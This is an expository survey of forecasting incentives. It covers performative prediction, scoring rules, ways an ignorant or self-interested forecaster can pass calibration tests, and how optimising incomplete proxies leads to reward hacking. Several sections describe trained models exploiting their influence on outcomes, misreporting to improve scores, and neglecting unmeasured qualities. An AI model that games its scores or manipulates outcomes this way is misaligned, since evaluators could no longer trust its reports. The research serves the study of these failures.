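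Typical errors can be much larger. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes under the Brier score, using 948 randomly generated influence functions. On average, the forecaster's influence was about as strong as in the first example. The mean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. The location of the fixed point predicted the error somewhat better than the strength of the influence did, so an evaluator can't judge the risk of error from the forecaster's influence alone.

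### Scoring a report against a fixed outcome

So far the forecaster has chosen the performatively optimal report, which has the best expected score after counting its effect on the event. A report is performatively stable if it has the best expected score when the probability it produces is held fixed. In the first example, a report of 1 is optimal but not stable, because it makes the probability 0.8, and the best report for a fixed probability of 0.8 is 0.8. Under any strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

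A forecaster can reach a stable report by repeatedly replacing her report with the probability it produces. If she starts at 0.9 in the first example, the probability becomes 0.74. Reporting 0.74 makes it 0.644, the next report makes it 0.586, and so on towards 0.5. In the bank example, the same procedure leads to 10 percent from any starting point below 60 percent and to 90 percent from any point above it. Nobody has chosen the fixed point for its score or its consequences.

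This distinction matters for AI because training methods favour different kinds of report. In ordinary gradient training, the model makes a forecast, an outcome occurs, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that its forecast would score better on that outcome. The adjustment treats the outcome as given, so under suitable conditions it leads to fixed points. Reinforcement learning instead favours whichever reports earned high rewards, even if they did so by changing the event. In the first example, it would push the model towards 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that even a procedure with the right incentives may fail to converge, or may produce a model that pursues some other objective on new questions.

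### Audits

An evaluator that can't remove the incentive to misreport might punish misreporting instead. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model with two outcomes. The further a report is from the event's original probability, the more likely an audit is to catch the forecaster, who then receives a fixed penalty.

For the event whose honest forecast is 70 percent and whose best report under the Brier score is 77 percent, an expected audit penalty equal to the squared size of the misreport lowers the best report to 72.5 percent. A penalty ten times larger lowers it to 70.4 percent. It never reaches 70, because a tiny misreport has almost no chance of failing an audit but still shifts the event's probability in a direction that raises the forecaster's expected score. Chan proves that, under any strictly proper rule, no audit penalty makes the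 original probability the best report unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a flat fee instead of scoring her forecasts. The audit penalty is then the only part of her payoff she can affect, and she minimises it by reporting the original probability. The evaluator must be able to detect misreports, and detect larger ones more easily, which Chan acknowledges assumes some knowledge of the right answer. It is also unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an AI system.

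Publishing the original probability can also make it inaccurate. In one of Chan's two models, confident forecasts make an event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems assured. If the candidate's original chance of winning is 90 percent, publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 64 percent. The flat fee with audits would still reward the forecaster for reporting 90 percent.

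### Forecasts conditional on an action

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents one. A forecast above 50 percent prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of 50 percent or less allows it. Boeken and colleagues propose asking for two forecasts instead, one with distancing and one without. The forecaster can then say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements remain true whatever the policymakers do.

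For this to work, the evaluator has to describe the possible actions in enough detail to account for every way the forecast affects the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If she doesn't specify the dish, a forecast that she won't enjoy her meal might lead her to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true.

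Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to manipulate the evaluator. Suppose a company will run one of two advertising campaigns. Campaign A has a 50 percent chance of meeting the sales target and campaign B has a 25 percent chance. The company asks a forecaster for both probabilities and runs the campaign she rates higher. If she is honest, the company runs A and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she says 20 percent for A and 25 percent for B, the company runs B and her expected loss falls to about 0.19. Her forecast for B is accurate, and her lie about A goes untested because the company never runs A. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt these numbers from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee accurate forecasts for every way a forecast might determine the action.

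The table shows the forecaster's expected reward, where higher is better, under the Brier score and four alternatives.

| Reward | Honest | Says 20 percent for A |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Company's utility plus a small Brier score | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Minus the squared error, without the loss from unpredictability | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score divided by the probability of the chosen campaign | −0.44 | −0.53 |
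| Brier score minus an honest rival's | 0 | −0.09 |

Paying the forecaster according to the company's utility gives her a reason to help it choose the better campaign. In the table, utility is 1 if the campaign meets its target and 0 otherwise. She also receives 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss), which rewards an accurate probability for the chosen campaign. Boeken and colleagues show that this combination works if the extra score is too small to outweigh the difference in expected utility between any two actions. The evaluator must therefore know a lower limit on that difference and be able to specify its utility. Hudson points out that specifying utility is often difficult, and that the method can fail when the outcome changes what the evaluator wants or whether it can report this honestly.

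Removing the loss from unpredictability requires less knowledge of the evaluator's goals but more data. The company can't calculate the squared error from one campaign, because it doesn't know the true probability. It can estimate the error by running the campaign in *n* similar towns after the same forecast, taking the squared difference between the forecast and the success rate *r*, and subtracting *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1). Boeken and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average for any *n* of at least two. The method would make 0.5 the best report in this section's first example if the event could be repeated, but a particular bank run happens only once. In the campaign example, the method removes the benefit of lying about A but doesn't penalise the lie, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the truth.

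Choosing the campaign at random penalises the lie. The company gives each campaign some chance of running, then divides the score by the probability of choosing the campaign that ran, so rarely chosen campaigns count as much in expectation as common ones. Chen and co-authors proposed this method in 2011. It requires the evaluator to know the probabilities and be willing to take bad actions occasionally. Hudson doubts that human decision-makers could commit to taking an action that is bad enough.

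Hudson proposes having at least two forecasters compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. Steering the company towards a predictable campaign helps them all equally, so none of them gains. In the table, the company believes the more favourable forecast for each campaign. If one forecaster understates A's chances, an honest rival can still get A chosen and expose the lie. Overstating B's chances also fails, because the company then runs B and an honest rival scores better.

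Hudson proves that the company picks the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports in which no forecaster would gain by changing only their own. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Under this rule, forecasters also have little reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes, although some randomness in choosing among acceptable actions can help.

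In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models to predict outcomes and let the training procedure exploit their influence on the decision. Without competition, accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. Accuracy and utility both kept rising when there was competition. Making two different predictions from the same model compete also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than training the model where its predictions had no effect.

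### Losing points now to gain them later

A forecaster who can't affect today's event may still be able to affect tomorrow's. If she cares about her total score over many rounds, she might give a worse forecast today to make later questions easier. This changes the questions but leaves the criterion fixed. An agent that can influence the criterion itself raises a separate problem.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a simple test of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A model predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next round. A model passes if it ignores this opportunity.

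In a second test, the agent plays a game against its own previous action. Defecting always earns half a point more now than cooperating but loses one point in the next round. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to value only the current reward, so it was supposed to defect.

Ordinary gradient-based learning passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often failed. The scoring formula had not changed, and each model still learned only from its immediate score, but models that had made their own later rounds easier were more likely to be copied.

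A short time horizon isn't a complete safeguard even without this selection. In the second test, Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It counted only the current reward, but an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too. Good rewards therefore tended to coincide with cooperation, and the algorithm overestimated the value of cooperating.

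Krueger and colleagues tried moving the models between copies of the environment, so that when one model made later questions easier, another would usually benefit. This greatly reduced the failures in both tests. Moving the models didn't work well in a simulated news service, where the model predicted which articles users would click on. Seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations tended to leave. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The change was faster only for models with accuracy above 60 percent. For less accurate models, there was less change with population-based training than with ordinary training.

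### Systems trained on data that they affect

These incentives can shape a trained system only if its outputs affect the data that later determine its score and the training process favours outputs because of that effect. A language model trained to predict text written before it existed meets neither condition. If developers retrain it on new text that its earlier outputs have influenced, the first condition holds but the second may not. Gradient training on that text resembles the repeated corrections that lead to a fixed point. The model's outputs may still change what people write, perhaps for the worse, but this training doesn't reward the model for making their writing more predictable.

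Hudson describes ways the second condition could arise without anyone intending it. A model might search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, either because its developers built it to do so or because it learned to. A model trained only on historical data might also begin to exploit its influence after release, if it has learned to pursue accuracy by any means. Neither possibility follows from the scoring rule alone. The experiments by Hudson and by Krueger and colleagues used small simulations with the influence built in, so they don't measure how often deployed systems behave this way.

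This can also happen in a more ordinary way, through selection between models. Suppose a company tests several versions of a news recommender on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one that predicts clicks best. Each version may have learned only from past clicks, but the company's choice can still favour one that narrowed its users' interests or drove away the users who were hardest to predict.

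## How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test announced in advance

A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to report what she believes, but it doesn't show whether she knows anything, because scores also depend on how hard the questions are. An evaluator deciding whether to trust her at all may prefer a pass-fail test. But if people who know the truth can reliably pass the test, someone who knows nothing can usually find a way to pass it too.

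### The calibration test

The best-known test is the one that the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1982. The evaluator groups the days by forecast, as Damani and colleagues grouped a model's answers by confidence. Of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, about 70 percent should be rainy. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, defines the error after *T* days as

*K* = Σ (*n*(*d*)/*T*) × |*a*(*d*) − *d*|,

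where *n*(*d*) is the number of days with forecast *d* and *a*(*d*) is the share of them that were rainy. The forecaster passes if *K* is small enough. Dawid proved that someone who reports the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated, whatever process produces the weather.

A forecaster can pass a calibration test by giving the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. Suppose each day is either rainy or dry and matches the previous day with probability 0.8. A forecaster who knows this gives an 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. In the long run half the days are rainy, so a forecaster who says 50 percent every day is also calibrated.

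This trick needs a known and stable frequency of rain. An opponent who controlled the weather could defeat it, along with any other fixed rule for turning past weather into forecasts. He would use the rule to work out each day's forecast, then make it rain if the forecast was below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise. Among days with the same forecast, the forecast would then differ from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points.

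Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can escape this opponent by choosing her forecasts partly at random. She can become calibrated on every possible sequence of weather while knowing nothing about the weather. Hart reports that their paper took seven years to publish, after many journal editors rejected it, saying the result "cannot be true".

### The minimax argument

In Hart's proof, forecasting is a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses each day's weather. The rainmaker remembers all past weather and forecasts but chooses without seeing that day's forecast.

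Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. She can work out the probability of rain each day and report it to the nearest 10 percent, so she says 70 percent when the probability is between 65 and 75. Over enough such days, the share with rain will typically be within 5 points of the average probability, and so within about 10 points of her forecast. The forecaster can therefore pass the test against any strategy of the rainmaker's that she knows.

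An ignorant forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy, so he needs one strategy that works against every rainmaker. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that if he could reply well to any strategy he knew, including a randomised one, then a single randomised strategy does as well against all of them. The theorem applies to games where each player has finitely many strategies and can choose among them at random. For example, suppose you have to guess whether your opponent has chosen heads or tails. You can guess right at least half the time if you know how often he chooses heads, and you can still be right half the time without knowing, by tossing a coin. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the rain game finite too, so a single randomised strategy keeps the expected error within 10 points against every rainmaker.

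Hart proves that *N*³ days are enough for an ignorant forecaster to achieve an expected error of at most 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 point. Rounding contributes at most 1/(2*N*) to the error. Chance contributes at most ½√(*N*/*T*) after *T* days, which is also 1/(2*N*) when *T* = *N*³. The proof shows only that a strategy exists, but other researchers have since published explicit procedures.

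The guarantee depends on the rainmaker not knowing today's forecast. It no longer holds if the forecast itself can change the outcome, as in the bank-run example.

### Extending the argument to other tests

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, call a test manipulable if some way of choosing forecasts at random is likely to pass whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. The minimax argument depends little on calibration, so it can apply to cleverer tests too. Suppose a test is fair to experts, meaning that anyone who reports the true process passes with a probability of at least 95 percent. Then a forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could pass with at least that probability by reporting it truthfully. If the minimax theorem applies, there is also a single randomised way of forecasting that passes with a probability of almost 95 percent against every strategy, and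 a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can use it.

Three theorems set out when this works for prequential tests, which use only the forecasts a person actually made and the outcomes that followed.

| Theorem | Fair tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sandroni, 2003 | Those with a verdict after a set number of days | Finite |
| Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008 | Those in which any failure becomes clear after finitely many days | No limit set in advance |
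| Shmaya, 2008 | All those that meet a mild technical condition (the set of passing records is a Borel set) | Infinite |

The theorems assume that the evaluator doesn't know what kind of process produces the data. They also put no limit on the forecaster's computing power and don't show how to find a strategy that works. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a prequential test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that takes a lot of computation to manipulate. This limits what the general theorems imply for real forecasters, but the calibration test can still be manipulated because there are explicit procedures for passing it. The forecaster must also know the test, or at least the probability that the evaluator will choose each possible test, because no single strategy passes all of them.

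Passing still has some value to the people who use the forecasts. As Qiao and Zhao (2025) explain in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, someone who acts on perfectly calibrated forecasts does at least as well as someone who knows only the overall frequency of the event. An ignorant forecaster who passes gives her users roughly this protection, but the evaluator can't infer from the pass that she offers anything more.

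### Asking for a complete theory

Olszewski and Sandroni's solution requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory before any data arrive, rather than just daily forecasts. The theory gives the probability of rain after every possible history, including histories that will never happen.

A simplified version of their test shows how this helps. The evaluator lists some infinite sequences of weather, beginning with one that is always dry. She finds a number of days *t* such that the forecaster's theory gives a probability of at most 1/64 that the first *t* days are dry and it rains later. The forecaster fails if this happens. For a forecaster who calls every day a coin toss, this limit gives *t* = 6. The evaluator does the same for the other sequences, halving the limit each time, so a true theory fails with a probability of at most 1/32.

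Choosing the theory at random no longer guarantees a pass. Whatever odds the forecaster uses, some number of days *m* is larger than *t* for nearly all the theories she might submit. If the weather is dry for *m* days and then it rains, she almost certainly fails. Hart notes that the minimax theorem does not hold in an infinite game where the player who names the higher number wins, and this test creates a similar game.

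The test's guarantee is weak because an ignorant forecaster will fail on some sequences, but those sequences may be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that they form a large set in a topological sense, which doesn't determine how probable they are. For any finite list of processes, the forecaster can find a random method that nearly always passes, whichever of them generates the data. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that the test is likely to expose an ignorant expert, and they don't recommend it. Their main version needs infinite data. Another version can fail a theory in finite time, but it has a small chance of failing a true one.

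### Knowing something about the process

An evaluator can do better if she knows what kind of process generates the data. Suppose she knows that the data come from repeated tosses of one biased coin, and she makes the forecaster state the probability of heads at the start. The forecaster passes if the share of heads in 1,000 tosses is within 5 percentage points of the stated probability. Someone who knows the coin's bias passes more than 99 percent of the time. But whatever method an ignorant forecaster uses to choose a probability, there are coins for which the chance of passing is only about 10 percent.

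Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) show in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that this success is fragile. Suppose an honest expert may know only the probability distribution from which the coin's bias was drawn, for instance that every bias was equally likely. A fair test must pass this expert too, so an ignorant forecaster can now imitate people with partial knowledge. They prove that an ignorant forecaster can again pass any fair prequential test that uses finite data. With infinite data, they construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate. It works because the coin's exact bias can be determined from the infinite sequence, and the distribution the forecaster claimed to know can be determined from the forecasts made along it. An estimate of the bias from finite data is not enough, however accurate it is.

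### Comparing forecasters

Testing two forecasters together can show which is better informed, even when both pass the calibration test. In the climate where weather tends to persist, suppose Ann correctly gives the chance of rain as 80 or 20 percent each day, while Ben always says 50 percent. Both are calibrated. The cross-calibration test, which Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed in 2008, groups days by the pair of forecasts. On the days when Ann says 80 percent and Ben says 50, it rains 80 percent of the time, so Ann passes and Ben fails.

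Feinberg and Stewart proved that an expert who knows the true process passes with probability 1, whatever the others do (summarised in Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019, *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*). They also proved that when such an expert is present, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only under a topologically small set of processes. Both results need infinite data. But Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that two ignorant experts can independently pass a comparative test even with infinite data (noted in Barreras and Riascos, 2016, *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*).

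Kavaler and Smorodinsky ask which of two forecasters is better, not whether either is right. They multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the weather that occurred, then divide one forecaster's product by the sum of both to get that forecaster's rating. This is equivalent to comparing their total logarithmic scores. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten, and one forecaster always says 60 percent while the other always says 10. The first gets a rating of 0.99, although neither has the right probability. If the two forecasts differ enough on enough days, the better-informed forecaster very probably wins within a fixed finite time.

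Comparisons are less informative if one forecaster can copy another. If a rival forecasts a 90 percent chance of rain on certain days and it rains on only 70 percent of them, a copier can say 70 percent on those days and get a better Brier score. Foster and Hart prove in *Calibeating* (2022) that a forecaster can stay calibrated and, in the long run, beat a rival's Brier score by the amount of the rival's miscalibration.

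### Contracts

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows that if expertise means already knowing the probabilities, the evaluator can't offer terms that real experts would accept but charlatans would refuse. An expert and a charlatan who hold the same belief expect the same payment, so if experts would accept the terms whatever they believe, charlatans would too.

The result changes if expertise means being able to find things out. Suppose a treatment has either a 75 or a 25 percent chance of success, and an expert can run a $4 pilot study that points to the right figure three times out of four. The evaluator pays the forecaster $37 to name the outcome she thinks less likely, and the forecaster owes $80 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who finds both figures equally plausible has a 50 percent chance of owing the penalty, so she expects to lose $3 and declines. An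 expert who starts with the same belief can run the study and cut that chance to 37.5 percent, so she expects to gain $3 after paying for the study. But a charlatan who is 90 percent sure of one figure expects to gain $13 and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to all experts will also be acceptable to charlatans with certain beliefs. The evaluator must also know roughly how much experts can learn and at what cost.

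Barreras and Riascos make two experts compete for payment. Each receives the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's, plus a small bonus, much as in Hudson's scheme for competing forecasters. An honest expert who knows the probabilities expects to earn at least the bonus, while an ignorant one loses money on average if her rival knows them. The scheme deters ignorant experts even when only one outcome is scored, but only if they judge the offer by its worst case. Two ignorant experts who give identical forecasts both collect the bonus.

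### Experts who know the truth and mislead

A forecaster who does know the probabilities can pass the calibration test while misleading her users. Suppose an analyst knows that on half of all days a fund has an 80 percent chance of beating the market, and on the other half it has a 20 percent chance. Her client buys whenever she says 50 percent or more, and she earns a commission on each purchase. If she reports the true chances, the client buys on half the days, and the fund beats the market on 80 percent of those days. If she says 50 percent every day, she is still calibrated and her commission doubles, but the fund beats the market on only half the days the client buys.

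*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) works out how much such an expert can distort her forecasts and still pass. She can blend high and low probabilities into forecasts that are correct on average, but she can't make her forecasts more extreme than the truth. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80 percent on half the days and 20 percent on the other half. She can pass by forecasting 60 percent on two-thirds of the 80 percent days and one-third of the 20 percent days, and 40 percent on the rest. She would fail if she forecast 100 percent on the 80 percent days and 0 percent on the 20 percent days.

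In another of their examples, a financial platform knows that the chance of a good market is either 5 or 95 percent. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, while precise ones improve the platform's reputation. Depending on how much the platform values each effect, its most profitable calibrated strategy can be to announce forecasts of 15 and 85 percent.

These results assume a process whose statistics are stable over time, an unlimited number of days, and a heavy penalty for failing the test. They also assume that users trust the forecasts as long as the expert is passing. An ignorant expert can pass too, but Jain and Perchet find that the payoff she can guarantee herself is generally smaller, because in their model knowledge lets an expert mislead users more profitably.

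### Calibration measures that reward honesty

The Brier score penalises the analyst's vagueness, raising her expected loss from 0.16 to 0.25. But it doesn't measure calibration, since an honest forecaster of a fair coin loses 0.25 on every toss. Since 2024, researchers have looked for a measure that approaches zero for calibrated forecasts (completeness), stays above zero for miscalibrated ones (soundness), and has its lowest expected value when the forecaster reports the true probabilities (truthfulness).

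Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found that existing calibration measures were far from truthful. They consider a three-day cycle in which a fair coin decides the first day's weather, the second day is always dry and the third is always rainy. An honest forecaster says 50, 0 and 100 percent. Over 300 days, the coin typically produces about five more or fewer rainy days than expected, which gives her a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster can remove this error by also saying 50 percent on the second day if the first was rainy, or on the third if the first was dry, even though she knows what the weather will be on those days. Exactly half of her 50 percent days are then rainy, so her error is zero.

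Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by calculating the error on every possible subset of the days and averaging the results. Offsetting one day's error with a later lie becomes less useful, because some subsets include only one of the two days. They prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy can achieve.

This measure doesn't guarantee good decisions for people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao prove that no complete measure with such a guarantee can be even approximately truthful for every process. The difficulty comes from people who switch abruptly from one action to another when a forecast crosses a threshold. Qiao and Zhao's own measure is approximately truthful if the outcomes are independent or if a little random noise affects the true probabilities.

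Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that a calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster submits all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes. The standard calibration measure can be badly misleading in this setting. If the true probabilities are all different and lie between one-third and two-thirds, each honest forecast forms its own group and the error is at least one-third, while someone who says 50 percent every time may have an error close to zero.

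Hartline and colleagues instead choose a threshold at random and split the forecasts into those below it and those above it. In each group, they square the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events that happened. They add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of forecasts, and average over all thresholds. If the reports are *r* and the true probabilities are *p*, the expected square for a group is

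(Σ(*r* − *p*))² + Σ*p*(1 − *p*).

The sum of the second term over both groups is the same however the reports divide the cases, so the forecaster can reduce only the first term, which is zero if she is honest. The standard approach divides by the size of each group, which gives her a reason to choose reports that form convenient groups.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends this to questions with more than two possible answers. It also proves that a truthful two-outcome measure is no longer truthful when applied only to a model's confidence in its chosen answer. Developers often have only this confidence figure, so they can't assume that the guarantee still applies.

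*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no complete and sound calibration measure is exactly truthful, even for independent events. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather for 20 days and rain is certain for the next 20. If the first 20 days are all dry, which has a probability of about one in a million, the honest forecaster's 50 percent forecasts look badly calibrated. She can then improve her calibration score by saying 50 percent instead of 100 on the remaining days. This example works for measures that ignore the order of the days, and the paper's general proof covers the others.

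Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures that leave a forecaster little to gain from lying in practice. The possible gain, as a proportion of the error, shrinks almost exponentially with the number of days. The measures subtract an allowance for chance error and add a small Brier term.

An ignorant forecaster can still score well on a truthful measure. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no knowledge of the process can keep its average error close to zero on their measure, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. The guarantees also don't cover a forecaster with other incentives, such as the analyst on commission, who may accept a slightly worse score in exchange for more sales.

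## What optimisation does to whatever the score leaves out

A proper score can cover a weather forecaster's whole job, because the weather service wants only a probability from her. Most work has several parts, and a score usually covers only some of them. An agent that wants a higher score has a reason to neglect the rest. The harm depends largely on whether the parts compete for the same time or resources.

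### Effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, but opponents expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardised tests don't measure well.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The evaluator gets a noisy measure of some of them and pays a fixed amount plus a sum for each unit measured. In the main version, the agent minds how much total effort the work takes but not how it is divided. Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for her salary. The school asks her to spend half on tested skills and half on everything else, and she does. If the school then adds even a small bonus for test scores, an hour of test preparation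 earns her more than an hour of anything else, so she spends all 40 hours on tested skills.

The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even when part of the job has a good objective measure and the agent responds strongly to pay. More generally, the evaluator should reward a measurable task less when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this helps explain why a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage.

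An employer can also restrict the competing activities or redesign the jobs. In the model, the employer should restrict personal business at work more for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, who already has a reason to spend the day selling. It should also give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another.

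A fixed wage works only if the teacher will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a fixed wage, since an agent learns nothing from a reward that never varies. The closest alternative is to keep the reward but limit how far the agent optimises it.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among *N* qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers *K* of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the score rather than by the designer's real aims, which training may have partly instilled. Wang and Huang prove that whenever *K* is smaller than *N*, the agent puts no more effort than it should into the unmeasured qualities, and usually less, and that the overall result is worse than it could have been.

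They call this inevitable, but the loss may be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score covers only one. Total quality is highest when effort is split 50–50. If λ is 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80–20 in favour of the scored quality, and total quality is 5 percent below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is 23 percent.

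Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because an evaluator has to check how the tools work together as well as individually. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, there are 55 qualities with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools but only 10 percent with 100. The SpecBench results fit this pattern, since agents passed tests of separate features and failed tests that combined them. But this count doesn't measure how important each quality is, and many of the 5,050 may hardly matter.

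In Wang and Huang's model, an agent rewarded with a single score that weighed every quality correctly would divide its effort perfectly. Their objection to having one grader judge the whole result, that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, is therefore unconvincing. The difficulty is in building a grader that responds to every quality, which has little to do with how many scores it reports.

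### A proxy with missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens if an agent optimises an incomplete proxy indefinitely. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people care about, and utility rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, the agent eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. The proxy includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the agent changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

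The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer uses a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality. The service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero.

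| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the agent moves resources from plentiful attributes to scarce ones. It peaks at 20, its maximum possible value, when all four attributes are equal. After that, the agent takes from the scarce attributes. The final step is the most wasteful, since the proxy gains only 0.14 while utility loses 1.86. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

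Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy can push utility below any level you care to name, whichever attributes it mentions and whatever algorithm the agent uses. This holds under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set.)
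- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are a common reason for the first condition to hold. Suppose two attributes share a budget of 10, and an attribute at level *x* contributes −2^(−*x*) to utility, so a unit matters more when the attribute is scarce. An even split gives a utility of −0.06. Now suppose the proxy counts only one attribute. If the other can fall to −5, the agent lowers it to −5 and utility drops to −32. If it can fall to −10, utility drops to −1,024.

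The theorem's drastic conclusion therefore depends on how bad the missing attribute's minimum is. In the recommender example, the minimum is zero and the designer ends up only 12 percent worse off than at the start. Many real attributes also have a minimum, but it may be terrible, as death is for a patient's health.

### Omissions that do no harm

An incomplete proxy can be harmless if attributes trade off at a constant rate. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes that share a budget of 10, an agent that puts the whole budget into one of them leaves utility at 10, as long as it wastes nothing.

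Leaving a quality out of the score can also be harmless if the same effort improves both that quality and the measured ones. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning, which may make an answer more coherent as well as more accurate. Optimising for accuracy then improves coherence too, but protects it only partly if some ways of raising accuracy don't make answers more coherent.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for things a score can safely leave out, however the agent raises that score. They call a proxy reward hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward, and unhackable if no such switch exists.

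They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone scores more than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom score more than the kitchen, which is worth more |

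Roughly, a designer can leave details out of the proxy if together they matter no more than the least important thing it counts.

Even the safe omissions in the table stop being safe if the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen 90 percent of the time, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.8. Switching from the second robot to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

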